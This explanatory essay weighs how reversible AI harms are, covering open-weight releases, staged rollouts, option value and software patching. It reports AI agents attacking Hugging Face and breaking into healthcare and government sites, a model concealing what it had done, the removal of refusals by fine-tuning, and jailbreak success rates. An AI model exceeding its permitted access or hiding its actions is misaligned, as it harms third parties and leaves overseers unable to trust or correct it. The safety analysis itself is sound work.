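Courts award money for both financial losses and harms that money can't undo, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Someone who gets back €500 lost to a fraud is roughly where they were before, apart from the worry and lost time. Someone who receives €50,000 in compensation for a fake intimate image is still harmed because the image still exists.

A rough test of whether compensation can undo a harm is whether the victim would have agreed to the harm beforehand for the same sum. Many people would lend a bank €500 for a month in return for a small fee, but very few would let a stranger publish such an image of them for any sum a court is likely to award.

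Some victims want a remedy that money cannot provide. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Labour MP Jess Asato had asked the court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. In November several people alleged that Grok had made naked images from photos of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). A payment might help them, but it would not restore their control of those photos.

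Compensation does not make a harm reversible, but it is still worth having. It can pay for treatment, and the prospect of paying it gives developers a reason to be careful.

### When people come to depend on a system

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours when the model was three days old, while OpenAI took six months to remove the much older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Switching off a hosted model is technically much the same whatever its age, but more people have built their work or habits around an older one.

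Suppose a fault does $1 million of damage a week. Withdrawing the model in its first month would cost customers $100,000, which is less than the fault does in a day. Two years later, customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would cost them $50 million. If the provider expects to have a patch in ten weeks, leaving the model running until then will do $10 million of damage. That now looks cheaper than withdrawing it, so the provider has a good reason to tolerate the fault even though it is as harmful as before.

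Firms that replace staff with a model can also lose the means to go back. A company that has dismissed its translators cannot quickly rehire them all, and if it has stopped training new ones, there may be nobody to hire. Suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can further harm a person who relies on it for company, as the grief over GPT-4o suggested. The provider may do less harm by phasing the model out, although this keeps the source of the original harm in use for longer.

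Developers learn more about a system as more people use it, so they tend to know most about its faults when it is hardest to change. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A staged rollout eases the dilemma only if the developer pauses long enough at each stage to learn something before people come to rely on the system.

### The record so far

Defenders of early release can argue that developers have corrected most of AI's harms so far. OpenAI shut spammers out of GPT-3 and reversed the GPT-4o update in less than a week. Anthropic fixed the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. If every harm counts equally, the claim is almost certainly true, because wrong answers alone must far outnumber every other kind of fault, and nobody acts on most of them.

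This is good evidence for releasing a product early if its worst likely faults belong near the top of the table, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. People notice a broken coding tool more readily than a slowly deepening delusion, so the known cases probably include too many faults that are easy to notice.

Counting cases also doesn't show how much damage each one did. Suppose 999 of 1,000 faults each cause $10,000 of damage that is later repaired, and the other causes $1 billion of lasting damage. The developer could truthfully say that 99.9% of its faults were correctable, but those faults caused only about 1% of the damage.

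The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since, AI has not caused a disaster on the scale of an engineered epidemic. If the chance of such a disaster were *p* every year, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. So with 95% confidence, the record rules out only a yearly risk above about 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for believing it is much lower have to come from other evidence.

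Four quiet years also do little to separate the risks that people do take seriously.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of four years without one | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 3% |
| 2% | 92% | 45% |
| 10% | 66% | 96% |

A yearly risk of 2% would be alarming, but it would probably have produced the same quiet four years as a risk of 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when models are improving quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the record covers only about three months of that model's use.

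Near misses are more informative than years without incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days. No comparable disaster followed, but the attack showed that a developer can fail to contain its own models for that long. If the agents had attacked a hospital's systems instead, people might have died before anyone switched the agents off.

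## Models whose weights are published

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. If a criminal ran similar agents from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the model's developer could not switch them off.

Such copies are easy to keep. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models the company published that August. The larger is about 65 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick, and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

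### Why nobody can recall a published model

A phone app usually connects to its maker's servers to check for updates, so the maker can patch it or shut it down. A file of weights contains only numbers and makes no such connection, so the developer can't force a patch on users and has no list of who has a copy. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in July 2025, as Gizmodo reported.

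The safeguards are easy to remove because training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A short round of further training can reverse this. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss this way by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

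Some attackers don't need to retrain the model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and succeeded 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

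In the earlier example of harm, a hosted model with a million uses a day caused 90 incidents before the developer stopped it. A developer can't roll back an open-weight model, so if people used one with the same fault just as much for two years, it would cause 10 incidents a day, or 7,300 in all.

### What a developer can still do

The developer can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. If it does so after 30 days and 80% of use moves to the new version at once, the two-year total falls to 1,700 incidents, 1,400 of them from people who kept the old version. A corrected version greatly reduces incidents caused by faults that users want to get rid of, but it does little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal will keep whichever version is more useful.

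Changing the licence after release affects even fewer people. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permissions irrevocably, so stricter terms could apply only to later versions. Those terms would not stop people who write ransomware, although companies with lawyers would obey them.

A developer can also ask the websites that distribute the files to delete them. This discourages casual downloads, but anyone with a copy can upload it somewhere else. The developer may achieve more by asking companies that sell access to the model to add a filter or stop offering it. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through these companies. A company may refuse, though, and an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without one.

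A developer has far more control if it hosts the model before publishing the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in hosted form on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. That gave it up to 12 days in which it could still change or withdraw the model. This is long enough to find common faults, but a developer that has promised a date will find it awkward to hold the weights back.

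### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman announced the plan in March 2025 and postponed the launch in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough (ActuIA). In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, said the standard was high because the model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI published the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

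Testing the model only in its released form would have shown how often it refused, which matters little if an attacker can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the attacker themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined someone with expert knowledge, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who still could not build such a model from scratch. The test had four steps:

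1. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden code.
4. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields.

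In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. No version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of software might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

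OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model was below the "High" level. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method, using a draft of the paper, unpublished details and a one-hour question session. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures not available online. It declined to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain.

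This is much stronger evidence than a count of refusals, and it came from a company with better training methods than most attackers have. But it shows what those methods could do in 2025. The weights have been public ever since, and attackers can apply any better method invented later.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the dangers of models that people could already download. It gave this question more weight than in earlier releases because it would not be able to intervene afterwards. During the tests, two rival open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. This made the added danger from gpt-oss look smaller, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

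Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such steps could make open-weight models dangerous without any one release standing out. If each release is 5% more capable than the best one before it, capability doubles in 15 releases. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what its rivals have published.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

An attacker can easily undo a refusal, but has to teach a model anything it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data would make a model harder to misuse. (Kyle O'Brien, the first author, did not write the 2023 emergency plan.)

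The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software searched every document for terms linked to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, or about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

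The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than an unfiltered one, and did about as well on other subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles disabled one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

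Even so, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which might cost around $100 to rent, while the attacker OpenAI imagined had at least $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good data would be harder, since the research dataset they used, including its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt, for example by pasting in a scientific abstract. No defence the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplying information this way. Someone who can find the right document may not need the model much, but a model that can explain it is still useful to a beginner.

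The experiment used small models and simple questions, so it is only moderate evidence about the strongest open-weight models. Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. It probably suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves little. The company removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way.

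AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that no approach available by July 2026 guaranteed the safety of open-weight models, though using several together could reduce the risk. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

### The case for publishing weights

A developer can't recall a model from a user who has a private copy. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, and GPT-4o's users lost access altogether. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't lose access this way, and it can keep its patients' data in the building.

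Outsiders can also study the weights and repair faults that the developer ignores. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could examine what filtering does. A repair reaches only the people who install it, but when a model is hosted, outsiders can usually only report the fault and wait. Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face had used one to help protect itself.

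Many open-weight models could hardly cause a catastrophe. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it naturally chooses appealing examples. Still, a bad diagnosis could ruin part of a farmer's crop, and that risk is too small to justify keeping the weights secret. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

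Defenders of publication argue that withholding an ability is pointless if people can already download it elsewhere. This is a good argument for the second developer to publish a model with that ability, but not for the first. The argument also assumes that the two models are equally cheap and easy to use. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a model with no new abilities may still let more people use an existing one.

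### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

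*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's several estimates of how far behind open-weight models are. The latest, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for hacking.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
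| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo) |

AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months on hacking for most of 2025. CAISI agreed with part of AISI's 2026 result. Both found GLM-5.2, from June, about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones, so scores on public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. The estimates also exclude models that the leading laboratories have not released.

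### The lag as a staged release

Because of the lag, society gets each new ability in stages. A laboratory has it first, then sometimes vetted partners, then customers using a hosted model with safeguards. Some months later, anyone can download a similar model and remove the safeguards, so defenders have until then to prepare.

The head start for Mythos Preview's abilities began in April 2026. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had also reached malicious users. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the head start had lasted four to five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well as Mythos 5, the next Mythos model, on three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had come out 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

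Nobody can stop every company from publishing model weights the way a developer can halt its own staged rollout. If the first months with a hosted model show that hospitals need another year to prepare, a company in another country may still publish the weights of a similar model before that year is over.

Software updates can also take longer than the head start. If the head start is 120 days and a hospital updates its software every 180 days, the hospital may be exposed for 60 days even if a fix is ready on the first day. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

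Defenders can use the lag to make rough forecasts. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later, one with similar hacking skills will appear between early January and early April 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would match the largest recent jumps, so such a model may take longer, but a bank planning its defences would be unwise to count on a delay.

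## When waiting is worth its cost

A developer can't take back published weights, so it has more reason to wait before publishing them than before opening a hosted model to customers. Economists worked out how to value this kind of caution half a century ago, while studying land use.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide whether to develop a natural area when its future value is unknown. An owner who leaves an old forest alone can still build there next year, but clearing it is permanent. If people may later learn how much they value the forest, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion that year. Waiting has no option value if no information will arrive, or if the owner can undo the choice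 for free.

Suppose a developer is planning for two periods with a new model. The model has a 90% chance of being harmless and yielding 10 units of benefit per period, and a 10% chance of being harmful and doing society 60 units of harm per period. The expected value of using it for one period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. If the developer finds out whether the model is harmful, it will use the model only if it is harmless, which raises the expected value of a period to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

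| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the power to withdraw | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Release now, with no power to withdraw | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait, while tests reveal the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, when only use can reveal the truth | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the developer can withdraw the model, it should release now, because releasing is worth 12, while waiting is worth 9 if tests will reveal the truth and 3 if only use can. If the developer can't withdraw the model, releasing now is worth 6, so it should wait if tests will reveal the truth. If only use can reveal it, the developer should release now, because waiting would lose a period's benefits. The right decision for the same model with the same risk therefore depends on whether the developer can undo the release and whether it can learn the truth from tests or only from use.

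The expected value of 6 for an irreversible release combines a 90% chance of gaining 20 with a 10% chance of losing 120. People who would not accept that gamble may prefer never to release the model.

Real tests are also imperfect. If they catch a fraction *t* of harmful models and raise no false alarms, waiting is worth 3 + 6*t*. That exceeds 6 only if the tests catch more than half of the harmful models.

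A small first release can do better. Suppose the developer can't withdraw the model and only use can show whether it is harmful, but releasing it to 10% of users is enough to find out. The first period is worth 0.3. In the second, a harmless model goes to everyone, while a harmful one stays with the first 10% and causes a loss of 6. The total is 0.3 + 9 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, almost as much as waiting for perfect tests. This works only if the harm shows up in a small group within one period, and rare or slow harms often won't.

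### If people learn by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy, in which each industry has to decide when to switch from an old technology to a new one such as generative AI. They made five main assumptions:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster.
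- After a disaster, some industries that have switched can't switch back.
- The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however many industries have switched.

Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one lies ahead. If *μ* is that probability and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, *t* years without one multiply the odds *μ*/(1 − *μ*) by e^(−*λt*). Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, so *λ* is 0.05. The probability is still 17% after four years without a disaster, then 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

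An industry should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. Adoption should start slowly and speed up. In one example, the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, half of the industries that have switched can't go back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. By the paper's formula, about 3% of industries should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30, and nearly all soon after 40.

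If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly when the potential damage is large, because that damage also grows faster, and a short delay loses only a small part of benefits that stretch far into the future. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

Private firms in this model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might even profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between industries, or a rule that bans the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date and lets other industries decide whether to use it.

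Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their numbers are hugely uncertain, so the 40 years is not a forecast. Their method also works only if the technology improves more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the dates, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people can learn about the danger without using the technology.

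### If people learn from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption. In his two-period model, regulators find out about a harm only if people use AI, and the chance of finding out equals the share of possible use that has begun. He compared this with "lab learning", in which the chance doesn't depend on how many people use AI. The table shows how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period.

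| How regulators learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Speed up | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists make no change |

An optimist here is someone who would release AI even if nobody could learn anything more. A pessimist would not, but might still release it to learn whether it is harmful. If the chance of harm in the earlier example rises to 20%, the first period has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. The second is worth 8 if the developer can withdraw a harmful model, so releasing now is worth 4 in total, which is better than never releasing. Waiting for tests that reveal whether the model is harmful would be worth 8, so the pessimist should release now only if no such tests exist.

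Gans's model also shows that the value of a staged release depends heavily on how much a small group reveals. With the original numbers, no power to withdraw and no discounting, the best first stage reaches 75% of users and is worth about 6.4, barely more than the 6 from releasing to everyone. The gain is small because a 10% stage would have only a 10% chance of exposing the harm, whereas the 8.7 calculated above assumed that it was certain to.

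Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where knowledge comes from, and each side is right about some harms. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and nobody can undo an epidemic, so the developer should wait for the results. A chatbot's irritating tone is easier to notice in use and easy to fix, so waiting for more tests may not be worth much.

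Schools are a harder case. Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of adoption that may be impossible to roll back, and Gans uses them as an example of effects that a laboratory can't fully measure. They can both be right. Gans notes that AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but may also give them new, personal ways to learn. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended small experiments over a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Trying a chatbot in 20 schools for two years would fit that advice much better than giving it to every pupil at once.

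*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposed a similar sequence. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses any trial results to approve or withdraw the system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined both kinds of learning. They recommend a limit on how far a technology may spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares too little about the harm. A company that goes slower than the limit doesn't weaken this guarantee, because going slower leaves open the option of stopping.

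They also point out that some side effects appear only with time. In those cases, giving a chatbot to ten times as many people can't replace a longer trial. To set the limit, the regulator still has to know roughly how large the benefits and harms could be, which is often the hardest part for new AI models.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma underlies these models. A technology is easy to control early on, when people know little about it, and becomes harder to control as they learn more. David Collingridge, who described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), advised people to prefer technologies they can correct cheaply if their choice turns out to be wrong.

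If withdrawing a harmful model costs *c* in the two-period example, and there is a 10% chance of incurring that cost, releasing now is worth 12 − 0.1*c*. Waiting for tests is worth 9, so waiting is better once *c* exceeds 30. Once *c* exceeds 60, withdrawing the model costs more than leaving it running, so the developer keeps it running and releasing now is worth 6, the same as if withdrawal were impossible.

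A hosted model can move from the first row of the table to the second as customers come to depend on it, even if the model doesn't change. A developer that requires customers to maintain a fallback keeps *c* low, so it can justify releasing earlier.

Delay alone doesn't solve the dilemma, because a developer that waits keeps control but learns nothing about harms that only use can reveal. Governments have a related difficulty, since technology often changes faster than laws and regulators can. Winter and Bullock call this the "pacing problem" in *Radical Optionality*, and argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open.

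### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after internal tests in September 2026, did not tell people about some things it had done or failed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from becoming lazy and giving up when it meets an obstacle.

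Because the model would have been hosted, OpenAI could have released it and withdrawn it later. But being able to withdraw a model is much less useful when the model hides what it has done, because the developer may take far longer to notice the harm. OpenAI also had recent reasons for caution. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it had admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian healthcare statistics site and US government websites.

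Customers probably lost fairly little from the delay because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month. If an old model is worth 8 a period and a new one 10, a customer who waits one period loses 2, not 10. But OpenAI gave up a product it could have shown at its developer conference, held on the day Kobie's report appeared. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would act when test results are unclear, because here the tests had already found the fault.

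### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and press reports differed about what that meant. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced a passage of Amodei's essay about pretraining, the first and main stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The essay also described other delays, so the confusion is understandable.

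| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining its next model | January, or later if safety work falls short | Anything its existing models can do |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its controls | Failures during tests and limited use |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Failures inside the company, or theft of the weights |
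| Using a new frontier model to research better ones | 14 days after training | Anything else staff use it for |

Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the pretraining delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were.

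Option value explains only part of this delay. Anthropic couldn't test a model that didn't exist yet, so it was mainly using the time to reduce the danger, which can also make waiting worthwhile. If waiting one period cuts the chance of harm in the example from 10% to 5%, without revealing anything about the model, a later release is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, slightly better than an irreversible release now.

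Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, someone inside the company would probably reveal it if the delay were fake.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step. Amodei also said Anthropic might lengthen it. He proposed a law covering all frontier developers, starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

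Fourteen days is short compared with the time developers have needed to understand their own systems. Anthropic took about a month to trace the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Häggström calculated that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would postpone this by only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. Even the longer delay helps only if people use it to find or fix problems.

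### What waiting costs

Delaying a model harms people who would have benefited from it sooner, even though nobody can name them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, getting it six weeks later means about 1,150 more deaths. But a six-week delay to a model may not postpone the treatment by six weeks, since a new medicine also needs years of trials.

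A rival may also overtake a developer that waits. According to Amodei's essay, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced a delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though they may have risen for other reasons.

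The safety argument about rivals is more serious. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company gets to powerful AI first, and 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone would make the world less safe, but stopping could be the safer choice if it might persuade others to stop. If everyone stopping would raise the chance to 95%, and the probability that the others follow is *s*, then stopping gives a 0.60 + 0.35*s* chance of things going well, which exceeds 0.80 when *s* is above about 57%. People who disagree about whether Anthropic should stop may therefore disagree mainly about how rivals would react.

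Häggström rejects this kind of bargain. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. But if a rival would cause it just as soon, one company's pause would not delay it, so competitors' behaviour matters even under his principle.

A developer that waits can at least learn from a rival that releases first. If the two models are similar, the rival's users will reveal many of the faults the models share. The developer that waited doesn't have to find those faults itself, but the rival's users are harmed by them.

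Delaying a release leaves the model inside the laboratory, where staff can use it and intruders can try to steal it. The delay may also speed up the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's help. If a company holds back a model for six months but uses it throughout to build a stronger one, the public is protected from the first model for six months and then faces a larger jump to the second.

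## Software betas and over-the-air car updates

Software companies have released products early and fixed them afterwards for decades, and carmakers now do the same with the software in their cars. Both industries have done this long enough to provide evidence of how often the fixes work and how often anyone checks them.

### Why software companies rely on patches

A beta is an unfinished version of a program that a company gives to volunteers, who accept more faults in return for getting it early. Betas and regular patches became normal partly because distribution became cheap. Companies once had to post a tape or disk to every customer, but an internet download costs them almost nothing.

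Personal computers combine parts and programs in far more ways than any company can test, and some faults appear in only a few of those combinations. Software companies seldom pay for the damage that faults cause, because most licences disclaim warranties and cap compensation, often at the price of the product.

Even a generous testing budget would leave many faults to patch, as Edward Adams of IBM found in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). Adams estimated how often a single customer would encounter each fault in nine large products. About a third of the faults were so rare that a customer would have to run the program for an average of 5,000 years to encounter any particular one. The table gives the figures for one product. The last column follows from the other two, since a fault that appears every 5 years causes 1,000 times as many failures as one that appears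 every 5,000 years.

| Average running time before a fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34% | Under 1% |
| About 160 to 1,600 years | 57% | 11% |
| About 16 to 50 years | 7% | 22% |
| 5 years or less | 2% | 66% |

If a company runs this program on 100 machines for a year, it will almost certainly see the most common faults, but it has only about a 2% chance of seeing any particular fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of running. If a million customers then use the program, that fault will cause about 200 failures a year.

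Patching the rare faults can also do more harm than good. Suppose one fix in 50 introduces a new fault that causes a failure every 50 years. On average, each fix then adds one failure every 2,500 years. If the original fault caused a failure only every 5,000 years, a customer who installs the fix gets two new failures, on average, for every one avoided. Adams concluded that customers gain most from fixing the few common faults, which appear early. Once a program has been used for a long time, most customers do better to fix a fault only after it has caused them trouble.

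These figures support the claim that a small first group of users finds most of the faults that matter in everyday use. But Adams counted failures without weighing how severe each one was. The figures are also weak evidence about security flaws, because attackers trigger those on purpose.

### Windows 10, October 2018

On 2 October 2018 Microsoft began releasing a Windows 10 update that deleted some people's documents and photos. Windows lets users move standard folders such as Documents elsewhere, for example to a larger drive. In April 2018, an earlier update had left some users who did this with extra, empty folders. ITWriting's *Microsoft’s Windows 10 October 2018 update on hold* explains that the October update was meant to remove the empty folders but also deleted folders with files in them.

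Microsoft's volunteer testers, Windows Insiders, had already encountered the bug. ZDNet's *Microsoft halts rollout of Windows 10 October 2018 Update* cites a report from three months earlier, headed "Files deleted!!!!", in the app testers use to report problems. Microsoft apparently overlooked such reports because only a few people seemed to have the problem, according to Engadget's *Microsoft pulled the Windows 10 update that has been deleting files* (2018).

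Microsoft later put reports of lost files at one in 10,000 installations. At that rate, a million testers would produce about 100 reports, which staff could easily miss among thousands of complaints about icons and menus. A company that ranks faults by the number of complaints tends to overlook a rare fault that does serious damage.

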